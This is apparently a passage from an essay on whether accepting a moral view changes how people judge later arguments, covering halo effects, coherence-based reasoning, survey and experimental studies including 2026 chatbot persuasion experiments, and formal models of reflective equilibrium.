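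Yudkowsky gives no measurements and calls the comparison a metaphor. A reader of his post warned against overcorrecting, since some things people admire deserve the admiration.

In an appendix to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, suggested how feelings might pass from one idea to another. In his model, the mind is a network of ideas. Each idea has a *valence*, a number for how good or bad it seems, and each link between two ideas has a weight. An idea's contribution to another is its valence multiplied by the weight of the link. If murder has a valence of −10, and someone links abortion to murder with a weight of 2, the link contributes −20 to her view of abortion. For someone who does not think abortion is murder, the weight is 0 and the link contributes nothing.

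Influence can also go the other way, from a person's wish to think well of himself to his moral judgments. Someone who thinks badly of animal suffering may remember that he eats meat and does not want to stop. He may then adjust the valences and weights until eating meat seems acceptable. Psychologists have found similar adjustments, called coherence shifts, in people reaching a verdict.

Tomasik does not claim that his model is fully accurate, and he is unsure how the two-way links should work. If abortion were the only idea linked to bodily autonomy, a person's opinion of abortion might overwrite her opinion of bodily autonomy. He suggests that bodily autonomy's links to many other ideas might prevent this.

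### Three linked ideas

Another way to prevent it is to give each idea its own score, based only on the arguments and evidence that bear directly on it. Suppose Anna's total score for an idea is its own score plus half the total score of every idea linked to it. Her three ideas are the belief that hens' suffering matters, the campaigner, and his claim about eggs and the heart. She links the belief to the campaigner, and the campaigner to his claim. All three start at 0.

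The campaigner's argument then gives the belief its own score of 4. Half of this passes to the campaigner, whose score rises to 2. Half of that passes to each idea linked to him, so the claim about the heart rises to 1 and the belief rises to 5. These increases raise the campaigner's score again, and the changes shrink by half every two rounds. The scores settle at 6 for the belief, 4 for the campaigner and 2 for the claim about the heart, although Anna has learned nothing about hearts and nothing about hens beyond the original argument.

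The number of links matters as well as their strength. Suppose Anna also links the belief directly to the claim about the heart, perhaps because both are reasons to give up eggs. An increase in any idea's score now raises each of the other two by half as much, so each round of increases is as large in total as the last, and the scores rise without limit. Real feelings presumably have a ceiling, but an idea that seems connected to everything could still set off one of Yudkowsky's spirals, even though no single link is unusually strong.

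In this model, the order of arguments does not affect Anna's final scores if she takes each argument at face value. In the network with two links, suppose she reads a good study that finds eggs harmless to the heart, which is worth −2 to the campaigner's claim. Her final scores depend only on what each idea has received directly, so they are the same whether she reads the study before or after the argument about hens. The order does matter if she also counts new evidence at half its value whenever it goes against her current score for an idea.

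| | Hens' suffering matters | The campaigner | Eggs damage the heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value, either order | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Opposition counts half, argument first | 5.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Opposition counts half, study first | 2 | 0 | −2 |

If Anna hears the argument first, she already leans towards the claim about the heart when she reads the study, so she discounts the study and keeps believing the claim. If she reads the study first, it lowers her opinion of the campaigner, which in turn lowers her opinion of the belief about hens to −1. She then discounts the argument about hens, although the study was only about hearts.

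Spreading approval can therefore leave a person with badly supported beliefs. But in this model, it makes her reflection depend on order only if it also changes how much weight she gives to new arguments. Research on the death penalty comes closer to testing whether it does.

### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

Kelly starts from the experiment in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read one study that seemed to confirm their beliefs about deterrence and one that seemed to disconfirm them. As Lord and colleagues had predicted, both groups found the results and procedures of the study on their own side more convincing. We would expect them to prefer its procedures if approval had spread from the conclusion to the method.

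Edwards and Smith (1996) found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them to be weaker. So some of the effect comes from this extra work rather than directly from a feeling. As Kelly argued, some of that work may be reasonable.

Researchers have had more trouble confirming that mixed evidence drives the two sides further apart. In four later experiments on two controversial issues, people again favoured essays that agreed with them. Many reported that their views on the death penalty had become more extreme, but their attitudes measured before and after reading showed no such change. On affirmative action, they did not report becoming more extreme. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who began neutral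 and formed an opinion. They found that the first kind of change did occur, but infrequently. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments to test whether evidence against people's views would strengthen those views, and found no sign that it did.

One-sided information does not seem to strengthen people's existing views. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), researchers gave 187 undergraduates information either for or against the death penalty. Opponents became less opposed on average, and supporters did not change significantly.

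These results limit how heavily people can be discounting contrary evidence. If people counted it at half its value, as Anna does, an equal mixture of evidence would make each side's views more extreme, and researchers should usually be able to detect the change by comparing attitudes before and after. They seldom do, so the typical discount is probably smaller than Anna's, at least after a single session of reading. A small discount could still add up over many years.

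These experiments also do not fully support the sceptic's claim. Nisbett and Wilson chose which students saw the warm lecturer, but the students in Lord and colleagues' study already had opinions on the death penalty, along with whatever knowledge and habits of thought had led to them. A supporter may have judged studies of deterrence the same way before she became a supporter. To show that accepting a moral view changes how a person judges later evidence, researchers would have to persuade some people of the view and compare them with people who had not heard the argument.

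### Does the analogy hold?

Nisbett and Wilson could call the effect of the lecturer's manner an error because the students who watched him without sound provided a separate measure of his appearance. Thorndike could likewise appeal to what was known about flying. If there is no similar independent check for moral arguments, it is unclear what it would mean to say that Anna's view of them is distorted.

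Parts of a moral argument can be checked separately. Whether the conclusion follows from the premises does not depend on whether anyone likes it, and Anna can test the inference by replacing the hens with a neutral subject. Medical research can settle whether eggs damage the heart. She can also read an argument without knowing who wrote it, which would have protected the students who marked the essay. If her belief about hens changes her verdict on any of these matters only because she feels warmly towards that belief, the comparison with the halo effect is fair.

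But no equivalent of the silent video can show how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a farmer's income. Anna has to judge that partly from her other beliefs about suffering, fairness and what people owe to animals. When she concludes that crowded sheds are wrong because they make hens suffer, one moral belief has changed another through ordinary inference. Her belief that hens' suffering matters is a premise of the argument against the sheds, whereas a cadet's physique is poor evidence of his intelligence.

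Even in ratings of people, qualities are not always separate. Yudkowsky calls the influence of good looks on judgments of honesty a clear bias, but he thinks honesty and intelligence may be connected, since finding the truth and telling it are related. Bingham's *Halo, Invalid and Valid* (1939) had already distinguished two kinds of halo.

The example of the three linked ideas suggests how much of the spread is justified. If Anna accepted the argument about hens on its merits, she has some reason to think that the campaigner reasons well about ethics, and perhaps a weaker reason to trust him about hearts. If approval had spread only outwards from her belief about hens, he would have scored 2 and his claim about hearts 1, which might be roughly fair. But nothing justifies the rise in her approval of that belief from 4 to 6. She trusts the campaigner more because he holds the belief, so his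 support for it gives her no new evidence. His support could be evidence if she had first found him reliable on other subjects.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed dividing an admired theory into smaller ideas and judging each one independently. A Marxist, for example, would assess Marx's theory of wages without giving it credit for his theory of class. Another commenter, "g", replied that some theories are hard to divide this way. In theoretical physics, one often needs the rest of the theory to work out what an observation is evidence for. Moral views probably include both kinds. The campaigner's claim about hearts can be judged separately from his ethics, but someone who refused to use any moral belief in assessing another could not assess most moral arguments.

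A defender of the analogy can point out that the students in these experiments knew little about their own judgments. Those who saw the cold lecturer tended to think that his accent had made them dislike him, when their dislike had made the accent seem worse. Anna could make the same mistake by saying that she rejects the farmer's conclusion because his argument is weak, when she finds the argument weak because she already rejects the conclusion. Asking her will not settle which explanation is right, and moral questions offer few outside checks that would reveal the mistake.

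One objection to the analogy is that misjudging something differs from changing one's standard. The students who disliked the cold lecturer's accent did not necessarily become harsher judges of accents. They might have enjoyed the same accent in a friendlier man the next day. The sceptic claimed that accepting an argument alters the criteria a person then applies to new arguments and new speakers. The halo experiments do not show this, and they measured people's judgments only shortly after creating the impression. A lasting bias that affects only one speaker could still make the order of arguments matter, but it would be easier to correct. If Anna found the farmer's argument reasonable when a trusted friend repeated it, her earlier resistance was probably a halo effect. If she still demanded more proof than she would have before her conversion, and had learned nothing since then that justified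 the extra demand, that would suggest her standard had changed.

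## Experiments on how one moral judgment alters later ones

Experiments on moral judgment rarely measure whether a person's standard has changed. Many record a verdict on a particular case, such as whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. Others record how strongly people endorse a general principle. The sceptic's claim is about how people assess new arguments after their moral views have changed, so testing it directly requires an experiment in which they assess such arguments.

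A changed principle comes closer to fitting the claim than a changed verdict does, because people use principles to judge other things. Someone who stops believing that one should always save the most lives will be less moved by arguments that rely on this belief. But she has lost a premise, just as Anna gained one when she came to believe that a hen's suffering matters, and she might still weigh arguments as she did before.

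### Beliefs that settle together

Theories of coherence-based reasoning explain how reaching a verdict could change the considerations behind it. They treat beliefs as claims joined by constraints. If two claims support each other, a person satisfies the constraint between them by accepting both or rejecting both, and if they conflict, by accepting only one. Each constraint has a weight, and people tend to settle on the combination of beliefs that satisfies the constraints with the greatest total weight. Since the verdict is itself one of the claims, it can also support the reasons for it.

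Suppose Anna is considering whether the hens suffer badly, whether the farmer's reassuring figures are right, and whether buying the eggs is wrong. She has a little direct evidence that the hens suffer badly and a little that the figures are right.

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| "The hens suffer" supports "buying the eggs is wrong" | 2 |
| "The figures are right" conflicts with "buying the eggs is wrong" | 2 |
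| "The figures are right" conflicts with "the hens suffer" | 1 |
| Direct evidence that the hens suffer | 1 |
| Direct evidence that the figures are right | 1 |

If she follows the direct evidence and accepts both the suffering and the figures, she satisfies a weight of only 4, whatever her verdict. She can reach 6 either by accepting the suffering, condemning the eggs and rejecting the figures, or by accepting the figures, approving of the eggs and rejecting the suffering. In both cases, she rejects something she had some reason to believe, and the question looks more one-sided to her than it is.

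The order in which she learns things can determine which beliefs she ends up with. If she learns about the suffering first, she condemns the eggs. When she then sees the farmer's figures, accepting them would satisfy a constraint of weight 1 but break two others with a total weight of 3, so she rejects them. If she had seen the figures first, she would have accepted them and later rejected the claim about suffering, even with the same evidence.

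She accepts the figures on hardly any evidence when they come first, but only on evidence with a weight above 3 when they come second. One point of this increase is reasonable, since the figures conflict with what she believes about the hens. The other two points come from her verdict, which she based on the suffering, so she is counting the suffering twice. Reconsidering all three claims together might not help her, because the two combinations tie.

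Liu, Wojcik and Ditto see little reason to think that moral judgments involve fundamentally different psychological processes from other social judgments, so they expect the same pressures towards coherence to affect both. This is reasonable, but it needs support from experiments on moral questions.

### Reporters and fairness

Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published one of the best-known examples of a question-order effect in 1950. Interviewers asked Americans whether communist reporters should be free to report from the United States, and whether American reporters should be free to report from the Soviet Union. The percentages who agreed depended heavily on which question came first.

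| Question asked first | Let communist reporters in | Let American reporters in |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters | 36% | 66% |
| American reporters | 73% | 90% |

A natural explanation is that people wanted to be even-handed. Those who had just claimed a freedom for their own country's reporters found it awkward to refuse it to the other side's, while those who had just refused it to the other side's were less ready to demand it for their own. In both cases, the second answer moved towards the first, as a theory of coherence would predict.

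The survey measured changed verdicts without giving respondents an argument, although the question about American reporters may have reminded some of them of one. The percentages also record each answer at the moment people gave it. Someone who had refused to let communist reporters in and then demanded access for American ones might have wanted to take back her first answer. The interviewers would have had to ask both questions again at the end to find out whether order affected people's final answers.

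### Do philosophers resist the order of cases?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman came closer to such a test in a 2012 study of professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Participants judged hypothetical cases in different orders. Some cases concerned the doctrine of double effect, which says roughly that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. For example, pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it uses him as a means, while diverting the trolley onto a track where it will hit someone causes that person's death as a side effect. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the diversion more harshly.

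The order of the cases affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as it affected everyone else's. It also substantially affected whether the philosophers then endorsed related general principles. This second result is more informative than the survey about reporters, because all the philosophers had considered the same cases by the time they judged the principles, and the order still affected their judgments, at least temporarily.

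In a further study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that giving philosophers time to reflect did not reduce the effect of order. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or who claimed expertise in it.

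Kelly could reply that the order of the cases led people to notice different considerations, so they had different evidence in his broad sense. This is less plausible for specialists who had known the standard considerations for years. Still, the two studies measured only verdicts and principles, so they do not show that a philosopher who saw the push case first would find a flaw in an argument that she would otherwise have missed.

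### One surgeon and one principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether judging a single case could change people's agreement with a principle, and whether the change would last. The principle was that in matters of life and death one should always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives. Most people agree with it, many of them strongly, yet hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may take a patient's organs to save five others.

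In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. The last story was about the surgeon for one group and raised no moral question for the other. Everyone then rated the principle on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember an exact answer. About six hours later, 67 of them returned, judged some unrelated stories and rated the principle again.

The people who had read about the surgeon agreed less with the principle. The difference between the groups was 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay, which psychologists usually call medium to large. Two thirds of the participants had dropped out by then, but their initial ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who returned.

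Participants had just said that the surgeon should not operate, so they might have wanted to look consistent. Horne and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which some people rated the principle only after the delay. Of the 373 people who began it, 117 remained in the final sample. Among those who rated the principle only after the delay, there was about a 67% chance that a randomly chosen person who had not read about the surgeon would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who had. The chance would be 50% if the story had no effect. Among people who had rated the principle straight after the stories, it was about 80%, both then and six hours later.

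So some of the change seems to occur without prompting. But the groups that rated the principle only once had 26 and 27 members, and six hours is short compared with how long people usually hold moral beliefs. Horne and colleagues also did not measure anyone's agreement before the stories. They inferred the drop by comparing people who had read about the surgeon with people who had not, which is sound as long as random assignment made the groups alike.

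Horne and colleagues think the story worked because it made people's own beliefs conflict. It is harder to find fault with one's own conviction that the surgeon must not operate than with a study of the death penalty, as the students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment could. People can still avoid the conflict by denying that the principle covers the case. Horne and colleagues suspect people will do this more often with convictions they have expressed in public.

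Another possible explanation, which Horne and colleagues acknowledge, is that some people agreed with the principle without thinking of acts like killing an innocent patient. The story would then have shown them what "whatever means necessary" could include. They might have agreed less afterwards because they understood the sentence differently, without changing their view about saving lives. Of the earlier examples, this would resemble Clara's refinement of honesty more than Anna's conversion.

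On either reading, the experiment measured a changed principle. It did not test whether people became more critical of arguments for saving the most lives, such as one about how to distribute a scarce vaccine. They probably would have, if only because they had lost some confidence in a premise of those arguments. Showing that their standard for judging arguments had also changed would require an argument that did not depend on that premise.

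### The same question a week later

A change that lasts six hours would be more impressive if moral judgments were otherwise stable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, asked people about the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In one, a shark is about to kill five swimmers, and a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw it towards a single swimmer instead. Another involves the surgeon. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

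Of the 288 people in the analysis of the first two rounds, about half changed their rating of a typical dilemma within the week, by two points on average. About one in seven crossed the middle of the scale, switching from opposed to in favour or the reverse. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Answers to two standard questionnaires about morality were about as unstable, although Rehren had expected the dilemmas to produce less stable answers than ordinary moral questions because the dilemmas are designed to be difficult.

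Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order in the first two rounds, so order cannot explain these changes. The odds of changing a judgment in the third round were about five times as high for people who had reversed it between the first two. This suggests that the earlier reversals did not come from good reasons, such as thinking about the dilemmas during the week or discussing them with friends, because opinions changed that way should last. A questionnaire on open-minded thinking did not predict who would change.

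By the third round, about 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma. These people accounted for about 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds, which is little more than their share of the sample. The self-reports may be unreliable, since some who said they had changed their minds gave the same ratings as before. Many participants may also have held steady opinions but answered carelessly, in which case the study measured noise in their answers rather than changes in their opinions.

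This research measured changes in people's verdicts. Random variation in verdicts cannot easily explain the difference that Horne and colleagues found, because it should affect both of their groups alike. But it could have a lasting effect on someone whose beliefs adjust to fit one another. If a passing mood leads Anna to condemn the eggs, and she then rejects the farmer's figures because of that verdict, the effect of the mood could outlast the mood itself. Participants in Rehren's study did not have to make a further judgment that depended on the first, so the study does not show how often this happens.

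### Talking to a chatbot with a moral theory

Two groups of researchers reported in 2026 that conversations with chatbots had changed people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They instructed one to reason as a deontologist, who thinks that some acts break moral rules whatever good they do, and the other as a utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being.

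In the first study, 124 people judged twenty dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all twenty alone. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome. In the other ten it would not, so it is wrong under both moral theories.

Comparing the two sets lets researchers estimate a person's utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. When she does not, she follows the rule against harm with probability D, and otherwise she accepts the harm. The probability that she rejects a harm that does no good is therefore U + (1 − U)D, and the probability that she rejects one that does good is (1 − U)D. Subtracting the second from the first gives U. For example, someone who rejects nine of the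 ten harms that do no good and five of the ten that do good has a U of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a D of 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and left the other inclination about the same. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe this as only slight decay, which seems generous given that the deontological difference shrank by about two fifths. The remaining difference is still considerable, but participants had discussed these same dilemmas, and some may have remembered what they decided.

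To see whether the effect would spread, Lyu and colleagues ran a second study with 274 Americans. Some talked to one of the chatbots about the dilemmas, and others judged them alone. Everyone then said whether they agreed with eleven proposed policies and how likely they were to vote for them. The chatbots had not discussed these policies, which included legal euthanasia, compulsory vaccination, restrictions on guns and harsher interrogation of terrorists.

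The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, and people with a stronger inclination were less favourable to the policies. Lyu and colleagues multiplied these two relationships to estimate an *indirect effect* of the chatbot. This effect was reliably negative for agreement with ten of the policies and for willingness to vote for each of the eleven. The utilitarian chatbot had no reliable indirect effect for any policy. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what the outcomes will be, whereas people worried about breaking a moral rule may prefer to leave existing policy alone.

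An indirect effect is weaker evidence than it may seem. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to the chatbots but could not randomly assign their moral inclinations. People who reject harm in dilemmas might dislike new policies for another reason, such as general caution. The chatbot could also have influenced opinions of the policies in some other way, and in the opposite direction. The policies have little in common politically, so people who had spent about an hour hearing why they should reject harmful proposals may simply have kept rejecting proposals.

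Lyu and colleagues measured changes in verdicts, which they summarised as inclinations, and in opinions about policy. They tested how long the effect lasted in one study and how far it spread in the other, so it is unknown whether anyone's view of vaccination was still different two weeks later.

### Five minutes on a small wrong

The conversations in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) were about more ordinary misdeeds, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor work, or a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight such acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

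The chatbot tried to change the participant's mind about four of the acts. It argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above 5, for severity if it was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. For the other four acts, it discussed something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all eight acts again 14 to 16 days later.

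| Average rating of how immoral the act was | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for severity (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot talked about something neutral (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The effect showed no sign of fading over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues suggest that it grew stronger, and the averages did move a little further, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically reliable.

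A more serious difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how unstable ratings tend to move by themselves. Suppose these ratings were as unstable as those in Rehren's study, with a correlation of 0.66. On average, a rating would then drift about a third of the way back towards the overall mean of about 6.1. Low ratings would rise by about 1.0 and high ones would fall by about 0.5 without any chatbot, compared with observed changes of 1.5 and 0.7 after two weeks. The neutral conversations do not adequately control for this drift, because the acts in that condition had a mixture of high and low ratings, whose drifts would largely cancel out.

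This calculation is rough, and Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say rule out the explanation. The immediate changes are also harder to attribute to drift, since people had given their first ratings only minutes before. The chatbot probably did influence the participants, but its lasting influence may be smaller than the table suggests. Randomizing the direction of persuasion for each act would avoid the problem.

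Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished. These ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for severity, people favoured more punishment at the follow-up, though not straight after the conversation. So a changed verdict on an act did not consistently change people's answers to a closely related question about the same act. A strong tendency towards coherence should have produced a clearer effect.

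Teng and colleagues measured changes in verdicts, though they describe the results as changes in moral values. A student who now thinks it less serious to hit a sleepy pupil with a ruler may care about children as much as before and have only accepted that a light tap does little harm. Researchers could test whether her values had changed by asking her about a case in which the ruler clearly hurt. Testing whether her standard had changed would require giving her something new to assess.

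### A test of the sceptic's claim

Researchers could adapt the chatbot experiments to do this. They might randomly assign people to a conversation in favour of giving up eggs, one against it, or one about cats and dogs. Two weeks later, a different speaker would give everyone new arguments from both sides of a question that does not depend on whether hens matter morally, such as the effect of farming on rivers. The researchers would plant the same number of errors in each side's arguments, such as percentages that do not add up and conclusions that do not follow.

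The errors would provide an independent check that most moral questions lack. If people persuaded about eggs found more of the errors in the farmers' arguments than in the environmentalists', and the other groups did not, then accepting a moral view would have changed how closely the persuaded people examined the two sides. Kelly might still consider this reasonable as long as they looked for real errors. It would be harder to defend if they also rated the farmers' sound arguments as weaker and could not say what was wrong with them.

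To test confluence as well, the researchers would need a group that assessed the arguments about rivers before having the conversation about eggs. They would then ask everybody about both topics again, preferably after several months, and invite them to reconsider their earlier answers. If the groups still disagreed, the order would have had an effect that reflection did not remove.

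## Reflective equilibrium as a standard that moves with the beliefs

Asking people to reconsider their moral views assumes that they have a way to check them. Moral philosophers most often use a check called *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with moral judgments about cases and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one of them, and she continues until the principles and judgments agree. Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955 as a way to justify rules of inference, which people test against the inferences they accept. John Rawls named it and used it to defend a theory of justice in 1971.

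According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls considered only those moral judgments that people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. In a *narrow* equilibrium, a person makes only small changes to these judgments so that they fit together. In a *wide* one, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology. Any judgment can be revised. Rawls called even his firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", and he allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically.

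Every part of this procedure depends on the person's own views. An argument or theory affects the equilibrium only if it persuades her, and whether it does depends on what she already thinks. If Anna now believes that a hen's suffering matters, a principle that denies this will fit her judgments badly, though it might have fitted them well a year ago. David Copp objected that such a standard of justification drifts as people change their minds. Rawls had already conceded that the course of a person's reflection might affect which principles she settles on, but he set the question aside.

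Catherine Elgin, a defender of reflective equilibrium, tries to limit the drift by presuming in favour of people's initial judgments, so that they need a reason to abandon them. Michael DePaul gives initial judgments no such priority, because he wants to leave room for conversions, in which someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes to see morality in a way that is discontinuous with their earlier beliefs.

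### A model that a computer can run

Critics have often complained that the method is too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, answered them with a formal model. It contains a fixed list of sentences about some topic, the negation of each sentence, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three desiderata:

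- *Account* measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments.
- *Systematicity* is higher for a theory with few principles and many implications.
- *Faithfulness* measures how much she has kept of the commitments she started with.

Each score is 1 − x², where x is 0 if the desideratum is perfectly satisfied. For account, the agent gets a penalty of 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every implication on which she has no view, and x is the total penalty divided by the number of issues. For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. For faithfulness, x is the share of issues on which she has dropped or reversed an initial commitment, so new commitments on other issues do not increase x.

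The *achievement function* Z combines the three scores:

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The weights α_A, α_S and α_F add up to 1. The agent first holds her commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z. Then she holds the theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. She alternates until neither step changes anything. If several options tie for best and her current one is not among them, the model picks one at random.

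This process always stops, because Z never falls and there are only finitely many combinations. Reflection in the model therefore meets the first condition of Newman's lemma, termination. It does not always stop at the best possible combination, because each step changes only half of the agent's view. A *full equilibrium* is a combination that has the highest possible Z and in which the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

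### Which judgment about the trolley has to go?

The philosopher Andreas Freivogel illustrates the model with the trolley problem, which Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. The agent begins with three judgments. A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters. A bystander at a switch may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not shove a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

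The fourth sentence is the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It implies the first and third judgments but contradicts the second. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

If the agent adopts the principle as her theory, it contradicts one of her commitments and adds one on an issue where she had no view. Her penalty is 1.3 over four issues, so x is 0.325 and the account score is about 0.894. Systematicity is 1 because the theory has a single principle, and faithfulness is 1 because she has not yet changed any commitment. Z is therefore 0.942. If she instead used her three judgments as the theory, the account score would rise to 0.994, but systematicity would fall to 0.75 because the theory would have three principles with four implications. Z would then be 0.909, so she chooses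 the principle.

She then brings her commitments into line by accepting the principle and rejecting her earlier judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley. This reduces faithfulness slightly but raises Z to 0.994, and the process stops there, at a full equilibrium.

The table shows what reversing her judgment about the switch would do to Z under each theory, if she changed nothing else.

| Theory | Keeps the permission | Reverses it |
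|---|---|---|
| Her three separate judgments | 0.909 | 0.848 |
| The single principle | 0.942 | 0.991 |

Reversing the judgment makes her position worse under the first theory and better under the second. The weights are the same in both rows, so she still decides what to believe by the same rule, but she now measures fit against a different theory. Similarly, Anna's suspicion of the neighbour's praise depended on what she had heard before but followed from a scheme she had held all along.

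Changing the weights can change which beliefs the agent keeps. If account has a weight of 0.70 and systematicity 0.20, the agent keeps all three judgments and rejects the principle. In this example, the agent adopts the principle over the three judgments only when the weight of systematicity is more than two fifths of the weight of account. Someone who has just enjoyed replacing three judgments with one principle might start to care more about systematicity, and would then handle the next conflict differently. The sceptic on LessWrong had this kind of change of standard in mind, but the model has no step in which the weights could change. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights should be part of the method, depend on the topic, or be up to each agent.

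### Compatible views that come apart

Even with fixed weights, reflection can create a disagreement. Beisbart and colleagues study an example with two rival principles and five other sentences, and give them no content. Suppose the first principle is that a way of treating an animal is wrong if it makes the animal suffer and acceptable otherwise. The second is that using animals for human purposes is always wrong. The five sentences could then be these judgments.

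| Judgment | Suffering principle | No-use principle |
|---|---|---|
| Killing rats with a slow poison is wrong | implies it | silent |
| Eating the eggs of contented hens is acceptable | implies it | denies it |
| Keeping hens in crowded sheds is wrong | implies it | implies it |
| Killing a hen painlessly for meat is wrong | denies it | implies it |
| Racing hens for a crowd is wrong | silent | implies it |

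Anna starts with the first three judgments, and a friend starts with the last three. They share the one about crowded sheds, and one person could consistently hold all five. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), Anna adopts the suffering principle and her friend adopts the no-use principle. Anna now denies that killing a hen painlessly is wrong, though she had no view on this before. Her friend denies that eating the eggs of contented hens is acceptable. Each has reached a full equilibrium, but their views are now inconsistent with each other.

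Someone who starts with all five judgments can reach an equally good equilibrium with either principle, and the model breaks the tie at random. Two such people could therefore end up disagreeing about eggs even though they had the same judgments, arguments and weights.

In this example, the order in which Anna considers the judgments can also affect which principle she ends up with. Suppose she settles on the suffering principle and starts her next round of reflection from everything she now believes. She then meets two vivid cases that convince her that painless killing and racing are wrong. Applying the same formulas, she first adds a separate ban on racing to her theory and gives up her new judgment about painless killing. She then drops the ban because it makes her theory less tidy, and returns to her position before the two cases. If she had started with her friend's three judgments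 and met the other two later, she would have kept the no-use principle.

Anna's starting point changed even though her weights stayed the same. In the original model, faithfulness always means faithfulness to the commitments the agent began with. If Anna measured faithfulness against all five judgments that had ever struck her as right, the two equilibria would tie again, and neither would gain an advantage from having come first. People who forget what they used to believe cannot make this comparison.

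### What 26,000 simulations found

In 2023 Freivogel reported a larger test. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and their negations, and paired each set with two random collections of initial commitments. All 26,000 set-ups used the weights from the trolley example. He looked only at full equilibria, since an agent who stops anywhere else can still improve.

In 13,621 set-ups, the agent could reach at least one full equilibrium. She could reach only one in 10,440 of these (77%), while in the other 3,181, ties let her reach several from the same starting commitments. Freivogel then compared the two starting points for each set of arguments. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (about 27%) it was the same one.

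Neither result shows a change in anyone's standard. The weights were the same throughout, so the divergence came from either a tie or a difference in starting commitments. Still, reflection left most of the simulated pairs with different views, which gives little reason to hope that differences due to upbringing will disappear.

Freivogel also asked whether the agents came closer together without fully agreeing. He called two sets of commitments compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise came from removing inconsistencies within individual sets. The initial commitments were random and often inconsistent in themselves, and an inconsistent set is not compatible with anything, so reflection would have raised the figure just by removing those inconsistencies. A second measure, which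 counted agreement sentence by sentence, rose only slightly, with somewhat larger gains for agents who began far apart.

Conversely, 17% of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible. Freivogel explains that only clumsy theories could accommodate both agents' commitments here, so each agent chose a neater theory that ruled out the other's. They then adjusted their commitments to match, just as Anna and her friend did. On the whole, systematicity still seems to help agents agree, because it leaves fewer theories to choose from. In further runs, the share of compatible outcomes was higher when systematicity had a high weight.

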